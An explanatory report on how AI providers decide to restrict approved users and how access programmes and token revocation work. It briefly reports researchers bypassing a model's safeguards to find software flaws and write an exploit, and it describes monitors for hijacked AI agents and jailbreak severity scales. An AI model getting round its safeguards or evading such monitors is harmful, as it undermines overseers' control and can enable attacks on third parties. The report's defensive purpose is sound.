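A provider can learn how a customer uses its technology from people other than the customer, as a case from cloud computing shows. In May 2025, Fortune reported that employees' concerns and media reports had led Microsoft to review the Israeli military's use of its technology. The review cleared the company. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that this was partly because "those who knew most told the least".

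On 6 August 2025, The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call alleging that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibit such use, and on 15 August it announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an outside consultancy.

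On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. It did not cut off the whole ministry. *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025) quotes a letter in which the company told staff that the decision covered specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services.

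The reviewers found support for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. But nobody examined the contents of the military's data, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out. Much like an AI provider with a zero-retention customer, Microsoft could establish which services the customer used and where, but that information could not directly show what the stored files contained. These facts were significant because the journalists had alleged what the ministry was using the services for.

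Few customers will attract an investigation by three newsrooms, so a provider can't count on the press to find the next case. Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), promised better reviews before it signs contracts related to national security. Such reviews would not catch a customer whose use changes after signing. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* describes another new measure that is more relevant to that problem, periodic checks on whether customers are following the acceptable-use policies when there are "new political circumstances or changes to sensitive projects".

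## How much evidence justifies restricting an approved user?

Microsoft had the findings of a formal review. An AI provider usually starts with weaker evidence, such as a flag from one of its detectors. How much a flag should count depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common misuse is among approved users.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 approved users, 20 of whom misuse the model. Its detector flags 95 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of legitimate users. It therefore flags 19 misusers and about 100 of the 9,980 legitimate users. Only 19 of the roughly 119 flagged users, or 16 per cent, are misusing the model.

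The figure is low because only 0.2 per cent of users misuse the model. Legitimate users outnumber misusers by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. People who expect a detector that catches 95 per cent of misusers to have 95 per cent of its flags correct are overlooking this base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) applies similar reasoning to air passenger screening. It estimates that a false-positive rate of 12.7 per cent would be justifiable, and at that rate the EU would need capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day.

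If 200 of the 10,000 users were misusing the model, 66 per cent of flagged users would be misusers. If only 2 were misusing it, 2 per cent would be. A provider seldom knows how many users are misusing its model, because it can count only those it has caught. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about fraud and suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, which can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. An AI provider could similarly run its strictest detector only on sessions that use a restricted capability.

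Real detectors can do much worse than the invented one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools for spotting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2 per cent of cases and the alarm threshold was set to catch 80 per cent of them. It flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7 per cent of difficult ones.

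Security testers' work is full of difficult cases, so the hypothetical detector might wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest testers instead of 1 per cent. In that case, only about 2 per cent of flagged testers would be misusing the model.

An overall accuracy score can hide this problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of finding employees who threaten their own company, gave two language models the same score for their verdicts, although one had escalated 3 people for investigation and the other 41.

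### A second signal

A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and independent of it. Among the users the detector flagged, it would also flag about 18 of the 19 misusers and about 1 of the 100 legitimate users, so about 95 per cent of users with both signals would be misusers. However, requiring both signals would miss 2 of the 20 misusers instead of 1.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a misuser as a legitimate user (0.95 / 0.01), so a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 95. They start at 1 to 499 and rise to about 1 to 5. A second independent, equally strong signal multiplies them by 95 again, to about 18 to 1.

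Independence means that a mistake by the first detector does not make the second signal more likely to be wrong about the same user. Two classifiers that read the same text are not independent, because an honest tester's imitation phishing email, for example, will tend to set off both. Suppose the second classifier also flags half of the 100 legitimate users that the first one flagged. Then 18 misusers and 50 legitimate users would have two flags, and the probability that a user with two flags is a misuser would be 27 per cent instead of 95 per cent.

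A better second signal comes from outside the text, such as a complaint from a company that has been attacked. But signals from outside the text can still share a cause. For example, one large foreign contract could explain both a jump in requests and a connection from a new country.

The way a provider combines signals also affects how many of its flags are correct. If it acts when either of two independent detectors flags a user, it catches nearly all 20 misusers but also flags about 199 legitimate users, and the share of correct flags drops from 16 to 9 per cent. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that combining detectors of AI-generated images could make alerts less reliable. When 1 per cent of images were synthetic, 57 per cent of one detector's alerts were correct, compared with 13 per cent of an ensemble's. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

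Corroboration is most useful for detectors that produce many false positives. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of computer-security alerts, one model of user behaviour added 1,425 false positives a day. The researchers left it out of their default system and suggested giving it a separate alert budget or acting on its alerts only when another detector also raised one.

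### Repeated looks

Errors accumulate when a provider keeps checking. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate users each month, and each month's errors are independent, 11.4 per cent of legitimate users, or about 1,130, will be flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99^12). The detector will almost certainly have flagged all 20 misusers by then, if they were active all year, but they would make up less than 2 per cent of flagged users.

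The effect is stronger when the error rate applies to each session. With a 1 per cent error rate, the testing firm would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one false flag among its 400 sessions each month.

Counting flags would solve much of this problem if errors were independent from month to month. Only about 2 legitimate users would receive three or more monthly flags in a year, while almost every persistent misuser would. But a malware analyst who triggers the detector in January will probably trigger it again in February. In the extreme case, the same 100 legitimate users receive all the false flags. The share of legitimate users flagged during the year then stays at 1 per cent, but each of those users receives twelve flags, so the count can't distinguish them from persistent misusers.

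*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for dealing with dangers that appear after a model's release, borrows the term "benign positive" from cybersecurity. It means an alert that correctly identifies activity that turns out to be approved, such as a penetration test. The paper recommends adjusting the monitoring rules after such alerts. For the malware analyst, that could mean recording the explanation once and no longer treating the same work as new evidence. The exemption should be narrow, because a user cleared for one kind of work could use it to hide another.

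Too many false alarms also make real alarms easier to miss. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff come to expect each new alert to be false.

### The threshold for acting

A provider can decide how much evidence it needs by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that a user is misusing the model, given everything the provider knows. Let L be the cost of restricting a legitimate user, and H the cost of leaving a misuser alone. Restricting the user has an expected cost of (1 − q) × L, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q × H. The provider should restrict the user when

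q × H > (1 − q) × L, which is the same as q > L / (L + H).

The limit for restricting an approved user has the same form as the limit for approving one, except that the harm from a wrongful restriction replaces the benefit of access.

If banning a legitimate firm does as much harm as leaving a misuser alone, a ban is justified once the probability of misuse exceeds 50 per cent. One flag puts that probability at 16 per cent, which is far too low, while two independent signals put it at 95 per cent, which is enough. Mistaken bans do happen, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

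Now suppose the provider can instead put one capability on hold for a week. This might do a legitimate firm only 5 units of harm, since its staff can do other work and the provider can undo the hold. If the hold prevented all the harm from a misuser, the threshold would be 5 / 105, or just under 5 per cent. A misuser could probably still do some damage with the remaining capabilities, so suppose the hold prevents only 60 of the 100 units. The threshold then rises to 5 / 65, or about 8 per cent. A single flag is still enough to justify the hold.

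A ban also requires stronger evidence when the hold is available. Compared with the hold, a ban prevents another 40 units of harm if the user is a misuser, but causes another 95 if the user is legitimate. A ban is the better choice only if the probability of misuse exceeds 95 / (95 + 40), or about 70 per cent.

### From a question to a ban

O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using algebra. They recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering the model's answers, and a high one for drastic responses, such as shutting the model down. They group the options into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, limits on what people can use it for, and shutdown. A provider can combine these, and its practical options for one suspicious user range from asking them a question to banning them.

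Asking a customer a question takes little effort, and Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini interface make it the first step. Google may email a customer to understand what they are doing, then limit usage, then suspend access, and close the account only "as a last resort".

The user's answer can also supply evidence that is not in the prompts. Suppose the testing firm is one of the 119 flagged users, and the provider asks it to have a client confirm the work. If 90 per cent of legitimate users but only 10 per cent of misusers could do this, a confirmation would lower the probability of misuse from 16 to 2 per cent, and failure to provide one would raise it to 63 per cent. These figures assume that the provider contacts the client independently, since a misuser could forge a letter.

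The drawback of asking the user is that it alerts a real attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that cybersecurity teams sometimes hide that they have noticed an intruder so they can learn the intruder's identity and goals.

Some responses affect only individual requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set up Fable 5 to pass risky requests to a weaker model, and deliberately included some cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably harmless. Rerouting a request is a very mild step, and the company required very little evidence to take it. It can still inconvenience users, because an update to the classifiers in June 2026 made them flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

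Other mild measures cover a whole account. After an account sends many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra safety checks on everything the account sends to certain models, which slows the answers. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their account pass certain thresholds.

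The next step is to withdraw access to particular models. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, and it acknowledges that this will sometimes affect legitimate work. If an organisation gives each of its end users a separate identifier, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. At the testing firm, identifiers could mean that a mistaken restriction interrupts one person's work instead of thirty people's, so less evidence might be needed to act.

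A provider can also reduce a user's access without ending it. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access under its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. It could therefore move a firm from the penetration testing tier to the defensive work tier, or return it to ordinary access. Suspensions and bans go further because they also stop the user's harmless work.

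The table extends the earlier example to five responses, again with invented costs. The last column shows how likely misuse must be before each response is better than the one above it or, for a warning, better than doing nothing.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Harm prevented if the user is a misuser | Probability of misuse needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Hold on one capability | 5 | 60 | 8% |
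| Step-down | 20 | 80 | 43% |
| Suspension | 40 | 95 | 57% |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 92% |

With these costs, the provider should respond to a single flag by putting a capability on hold. It should lift the hold if a client confirms the firm's work, and suspend the firm if it can't produce a client. Two independent signals barely justify a ban. The threshold for a ban rises from 70 per cent when a hold is the only alternative to 92 per cent when suspension is also available, because a suspension already prevents most of the harm.

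The type of evidence matters as well as the amount. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that treats broken rules and unusual behaviour differently. If an agent tries to email someone other than the recipient the user named, the monitor blocks the action. If the agent makes far more tool calls than usual for that kind of task, the monitor pauses it and asks it to reconsider. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the monitor reduced the rate of successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent without making the agent less useful.

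A provider could treat users in much the same way, responding firmly when someone breaks a written condition of access and asking about activity that is merely unusual. The monitor raises its limit by half after each pause to avoid repeated interruptions, but this would not carry over to users because a malicious one could exploit it by escalating gradually.

How quickly a provider must act also affects whether a person or an automated system should decide. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where a person would be too slow, such as blocking an answer that explains how to design a new pathogen. A ban can usually wait for a person to review the case if the provider has already suspended access to the dangerous capability.

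### When the harm is unknown

The formula's weak point is H, because a provider rarely knows how much harm a misuser would do. The table assumes 100 units. If the true figure were 1,000 and each response prevented ten times as much harm, a single flag would justify suspension. At 10, the same flag would not justify even a warning.

Better evidence makes the decision less sensitive to H. At a 95 per cent probability of misuse, the best response is a suspension if H is 10 and a ban if H is 100 or 1,000. A provider that can't estimate the harm can therefore often make a better decision by keeping a hold in place while it looks for an independent second signal.

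Even experts with the same facts can disagree about the harm. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could demonstrate the same exploit.

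Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is the right way to estimate H, because the formula should count only the harm that a restriction would prevent. That excludes any harm the user could do just as easily with another model.

Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would help a provider rank cases, but it would not give a value for H, which has to be in the same units as the harm of restricting a legitimate user.

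If H exceeds 499 times L, the threshold falls below 0.2 per cent, which is the base rate in the example. The provider should then restrict every approved user before any detector fires, so the formula no longer helps it choose between users. In that case the original approvals were a mistake, and the provider needs either much stricter entry checks or a less dangerous form of access.

Providers also bear only part of the harm from wrongful bans and undetected misuse. A wrongful ban mainly hurts the user, and undetected misuse mainly hurts the victims, while the provider loses revenue whenever it restricts a paying customer. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the risk of losing money, reputation and customers may lead companies to set the bar for intervention too high, which could be catastrophic. They recommend that companies decide before an incident what will trigger action and who has authority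 to take it. This will make it harder for a company to demand extra evidence when the suspect is one of its largest customers.

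## What must users do to keep access today?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their triggers for action in the terms of their access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. These public terms set no expiry date for approvals. Users keep access by continuing to meet conditions, most of which concern account security, whom the work is for and what records the provider can see. Few require the provider to ask again what the user wants the model for.

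### What an approval covers

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), offers approved users two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, while Red is for authorised attacks on systems and controlled research into software flaws. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

An organisation's tier determines which models refuse fewer security requests. With Blue, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval. A Blue user who wants relaxed safeguards on the newest models therefore has to pass another review. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak and users turn it on for their requests, so the ordinary safeguards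 still apply to an approved tester's everyday questions.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government.

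All three tiers include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the programme will cover future models. A member approved today therefore seems likely to get a stronger model later without the kind of separate approval that OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would extend the programme to Mythos-class models, it told existing members that they did not need to do anything. This saves members trouble, but Anthropic would have to manage the added risk of a stronger model by adjusting each tier's safeguards, because it would not reassess the user.

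### Security keys, settings and seats

An individual Daybreak user must have an eligible paid plan, turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and register at least one physical security key. OpenAI accepts only keys that meet the FIDO2 sign-in standard and hold the login secret on the device, where nobody can copy it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. A thief who has only a user's password therefore can't get into the approved account.

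The deadline for existing users has moved from 1 September 2026, the date given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, to 1 October, the date in OpenAI's current guidance. According to Biometric Update, users who missed the deadline would keep ChatGPT but step down from special access to the standard level.

Users have to keep meeting the condition after the deadline. OpenAI can remove approval from anyone who disables Advanced Account Security, no longer has a qualifying key on the account, or moves to a plan that does not qualify. A user who corrects the problem still has to reapply, and OpenAI may refuse. If the security setup was the cause, reapplying includes a new identity check.

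Someone who had taken over an account might well turn off its protections, and a new identity check would establish who controls it now. The check still seems harsh when the user could have changed a setting by mistake. OpenAI's guidance is also a little inconsistent about whether a new check is needed, because it describes some users who stay identity-verified while a faulty security setup suspends their access. Those users may only need to fix the setup.

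A user who loses a physical key can still sign in with another registered key, or use a saved recovery code to start account recovery, which involves a 48-hour wait. Starting recovery does not by itself end the trusted access. A user who has lost every sign-in method and every recovery code may permanently lose the whole account, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the protections.

Anthropic focuses on the keys that let an organisation's software send requests to the model. To hold Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it replaces these keys at least every seven days and that its staff sign in with a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. It recommends switching to a system that lets software prove its identity without a stored key. In Anthropic's developer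 console, Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require organisations to turn keys off.

Rules like these would have limited the attacks described earlier, in which criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. If the owner had replaced its keys every seven days, the criminals could have used the stolen one for at most a week, unless they also stole its replacement.

The console checks some settings automatically and keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. Other conditions rely on the organisation's own attestation. For Red Team Access, these include running background checks, controlling the devices its staff use and restricting outgoing network traffic. If the security-testing firm stopped running background checks on new staff, its account settings would not show it.

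Anthropic also caps the number of people who can use its higher tiers at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds it loses the relaxed safeguards in every workspace until the number comes down. For example, an organisation with 70 Red Team Access testers and 5 administrators could interrupt everyone's work by appointing one more administrator from another department. Removing that person would restore access without a new application. This penalty affects more people than OpenAI's penalty for a missing security key, but it is much easier to undo.

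Staff can join and leave within the limit. An administrator can add new users to the higher tiers without applying again, but those users must belong to the team named in the application and meet the security requirements.

### A fault in OpenAI's own verification

OpenAI corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised, telling users that "this was our error", and emailed the account holders to ask them to verify again and reapply. OpenAI reviews these applications under its current requirements and does not guarantee that it will restore access. Users whose access did not change do not need to verify again.

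OpenAI's notice does not give the number of accounts or describe the fault, so it is unclear whether any unsuitable users were approved. The case is an example of approvals that were unsound from the start, since neither the users nor their work had changed. Unlike applicants who lie, these users did not cause the problem and may have had no way of knowing about it.

OpenAI had good reason to redo a faulty check, because the approval depended on it. Whether access had to stop in the meantime is less clear. For the hardware keys, OpenAI set a deadline and let existing users keep access until then, and it could similarly have given the affected Blue users a few weeks. If the fault had let people through without confirming who they were, some of them could have been impostors, and removing access immediately would have been reasonable. If OpenAI had checked the users properly and then lost the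 records, nearly all the people who lost access would have been legitimate users.

Applying current requirements turns the repair of one check into a full reassessment, which a user could fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault.

### Work for clients and customers

Both companies approve users for internal work and treat outside customers separately. OpenAI bars users from reselling Daybreak or giving outsiders access to it, and directs users who want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. A purchase or contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

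Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product that a member offers to customers. One route covers managed services, in which the member's own staff use Claude, review the work, and give the customer only the finished result. Another covers defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

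The security-testing firm would need approval for a managed service before testing clients' systems. It would have to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer would have to sign off. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in about a week. The firm could not get approval to give clients a penetration-testing tool to operate themselves, because the product route covers only defensive work. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

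Moving into client work therefore triggers a new review if the firm reports the move. Otherwise, Anthropic has to notice the change in the firm's activity. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email Anthropic sent to a successful applicant shortly before the three tiers arrived, limited the relaxed safeguards to the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic also mentioned ongoing monitoring and its right to narrow or revoke the approval if activity fell outside those uses. Under the current programme, Anthropic can narrow or revoke approval at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

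Tying access to the use described in the application gives applicants a reason to be vague, because a specific description makes it easier to go outside the approved use. A provider that wants specific descriptions has to make it easy to add new uses. Anthropic's members can't edit an application after submitting it, but they can submit more applications for client services and higher tiers.

### Letting the provider see the work

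Anthropic requires members of its cybersecurity programme to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work.

Joining OpenAI's Daybreak programme does not give a customer zero data retention. A customer that already has zero data retention can use even GPT-6 Cyber, but must first set up the Private Safety Processing feature.

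Anthropic is trying to offer the privacy of zero retention without losing the records. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store their data on cloud infrastructure they control. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. This would preserve the user's history, but if the customer itself misused the model, Anthropic would have to rely on its automated detection.

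The retention rule also affects customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. Anthropic requires human review of automated flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support it, so the cybersecurity programme is open there only to organisations with a retention exemption. Users of Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

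Anthropic decides who gets access on these platforms, even though Google, Microsoft or Amazon runs the service. An administrator proves control of a Google Cloud project or a Microsoft subscription by linking it to the organisation's Anthropic account. The organisation can link more cloud accounts after approval without a new application, so one check on it can cover several accounts with different cloud companies.

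### Biology programmes and the duty to report changes

Customers in OpenAI's biology programme for mainline models must notify the company in writing if information in their application is no longer accurate or complete, under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Failure to do so is a material breach of the agreement. Customers may use the programme only for the research activities in their approved application, and must be willing to supply further documents throughout the period of access.

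The duty covers only what the application form asked. A laboratory that changes owners, for example, has to report the sale only if it makes one of the laboratory's answers wrong or incomplete. If the form never asked who owned the laboratory, the laboratory could argue that all its answers were still true. A provider that wants to hear about a particular change should therefore ask about it on the form, even if the answer would not affect the initial decision.

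OpenAI also requires customers to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Under the terms, the customer states that it has basic controls against insider threats, such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. OpenAI therefore relies on employers to do some of the repeated checking of individual staff.

OpenAI runs a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research. The application form, *Request access*, asks applicants to do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have a person accountable for safety, and promptly remove staff access that is no longer needed. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check.

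OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier biology. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. Both tiers are for internal work by authorised staff, who may not share credentials.

OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research includes the more capable model. This is probably because it trusts Research organisations more after their additional review, and because strict monitoring would interrupt more of their legitimate work. The arrangement makes sense if the main danger is an unsuitable applicant. It protects less well against approved laboratories or employees who turn to misuse later, because the review took place before they changed, and the more capable model could do more harm.

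OpenAI also runs a programme for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, its models can give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons, and the company still monitors closely for abuse.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos models for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by the release of Mythos 5.1, and researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

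### Which checks happen again

The table compares the programmes with the most detailed public conditions. The last column includes events that lead directly to a loss of access and events that lead to a new review.

| Programme | Checks at entry | Checks or conditions that continue | Events that trigger review or loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak, individuals | Age, identity, intended use | Paid plan, account security, hardware key, monitoring of activity | Lapsed plan or security setting, suspicious activity, fault in OpenAI's verification |
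| Daybreak, organisations | Organisation, security work, intended use | Internal use, authorised targets, monitoring of activity | Suspicious activity, request for Red or GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cyber Verification Program | Identity or business registration, security work, proof of expertise for higher tiers | Key rules, seat limits, data retention, monitoring of activity | Policy violation, too many users, new client service, request for a higher tier |
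| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisation, authority to apply, research purpose | Approved uses, insider controls, accurate application | Changed information, suspected misuse, request for more documents |
| GPT-Rosalind | Identity, public benefit, governance, security | Internal use, monitoring that is stricter for Discovery | Request to move from Discovery to Research |

These programmes usually check a user's identity and expertise once, though some changes trigger a new check (event-triggered vetting). They monitor use continuously, and the checks that recur automatically mostly concern account settings and activity. None of them publishes a schedule for periodic vetting, which would repeat the identity and expertise checks at fixed intervals.

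Existing users do have to act by some fixed dates. The hardware-key deadline and Anthropic's rules for 15 December apply to them as well as to new users. OpenAI will also remove an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, which affects the few customers who still have approval for it. An approval for a single named model ends when the model is retired, so the provider can use the retirement to reassess that model's users. But a provider can also introduce a new security setting or retire a model without reconsidering a user's purpose.

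Evidence from the original application can go out of date after approval. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if its business registration is at least a year old, it has public information about its services, and it employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a client reference, a test report or a statement of work from the last 12 months. Anthropic's guide to the programme gives no date for renewing any of this. If both certified testers resigned a month after approval, the firm would no longer meet the standard it applied under, but its account could look much the same.

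A fixed renewal date would catch that change, though it could take months. Requiring the firm to report the loss of key staff could catch it sooner, if the firm complied. OpenAI's biology terms show that it is willing to impose such a requirement, and its Daybreak guidance already makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope.

The programmes' public pages also omit how many approvals the companies have revoked. Outsiders could use that number, along with the number of approved users, to make a first estimate of how often these users turn out to be unsuitable. They would also need the reasons for the revocations, which can range from an expired payment plan to an attack on a hospital. Even with those reasons, a low count would be hard to interpret, because it could result from either good conduct or poor detection.

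## How is access withdrawn, and how quickly does it end?

After a provider decides to revoke an approval, its servers must start rejecting the user's requests. How soon that happens depends on where the servers check permission and what kind of credential the user's software presents.

### The path of one request

Suppose OpenAI has approved the security-testing firm, and an employee uses a tool to check a login page for flaws. The tool sends the employee's prompt to OpenAI's servers with an API key, a secret string that identifies the firm's account.

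OpenAI relaxes its safeguards only for requests that meet several conditions. The organisation must have approval, and one of its owners must have enabled Daybreak for the project (a subdivision of the account). The API key must belong to that project, the approval must cover the chosen model, and the request must select the right access tier. Safety classifiers can still block a request that meets all these conditions. OpenAI warns customers with zero data retention that an error may arrive partway through an answer.

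Cancelling the organisation's approval affects all thirty employees, switching off one project affects the team that uses it, and disabling a key stops whoever holds it. If OpenAI restored the usual safeguards but left the key working, the organisation would still have ordinary access.

A large customer may add checks of its own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which more than 12,000 developers at PayPal reach models from several companies. A developer's software presents an internal credential and never holds the model company's key. The gateway confirms who the developer is, checks whether they may use the model, fetches the company's key and forwards the request. PayPal can therefore cut off one developer without replacing a key that others depend on.

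Checking every request can add little delay. In a benchmark at more than 2,200 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds. The test was somewhat favourable because all the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could confirm it from memory, which saves time but can give an out-of-date answer.

### Keys, sessions and tokens

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines an API key as a static credential, and many keys work until someone disables them. A session token is a temporary credential that the server issues when a person signs in and that the person's browser or app sends with each later request. Many systems also use an access token that lasts about an hour and a longer-lived refresh token that the software exchanges for a new access token.

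How quickly a token stops working after the issuer cancels it depends on the token's design. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) contrasts two designs. A self-contained token carries all the information the receiving server needs, so the server can accept it without contacting the issuer. It keeps working until it expires, unless the issuer has another way to warn the receiving servers. The other kind refers to a record that the issuer keeps, and the receiving server has to look up that record every time, so the next request fails once the issuer cancels the record.

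Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft says that if an administrator deletes a user's account, Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to respond because it waits for the existing token to expire.

Access tokens with shorter lifetimes reduce how long a user can keep access after withdrawal, but they need more renewals. A five-minute token needs twelve times as many as a one-hour token, and the user could still have access for up to five minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

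OpenAI may have moved towards checking a project's settings at each request. In August 2026, it told administrators to create a new key or refresh the project's credentials after changing a Daybreak setting. It now tells them to allow up to about 15 minutes for project changes to take effect. The new advice is consistent with checking at each request but does not prove it.

### Standards that carry a revocation

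OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. Under its revocation procedure, software that holds a token sends the issuer a request to cancel it, and the issuer does so after confirming that the token belongs to that software. This works well when someone logs out or uninstalls an app, but an attacker holding a token has no reason to send the request. The issuer can also cancel tokens on its own initiative, but Lodderstedt and colleagues, who wrote the procedure, left open how it should notify servers of the cancellation when they accept self-contained tokens.

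*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool or an outside identity service send an issuer a request to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is a standard that lets companies warn each other directly. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it in September 2025. One system can notify another that it has revoked a session, that a credential has changed, or that a user's risk level has moved between low, medium and high. The message can concern one session, one person or a whole customer organisation. None of the message types covers a change in what a user is doing, so an AI provider would probably have to send that as a change in risk level, with a reason attached.

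Microsoft's version connects Entra to services such as email and file storage. As Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains, the two sides exchange security events as they happen, so a service can refuse a token that has not yet expired. Microsoft documents these delays:

| Change | Time until the service enforces it |
|---|---|
| Account disabled, password reset or sessions revoked | Usually near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
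| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | Immediate |
| Change to an access policy or group membership | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates |
| Account disabled, but the user's software does not support the system | Up to an hour, when the default token expires |

A mild measure can take longer than a severe one. If an administrator reduces a user's access by moving them to another group, the change may take a day to apply, while revoking all the user's sessions takes minutes. Microsoft recommends revoking the sessions when a group change is urgent.

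Under this system, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that expiry matters less now that events end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. If a revocation message failed to arrive, a thief could use the token for up to 28 hours instead of one hour.

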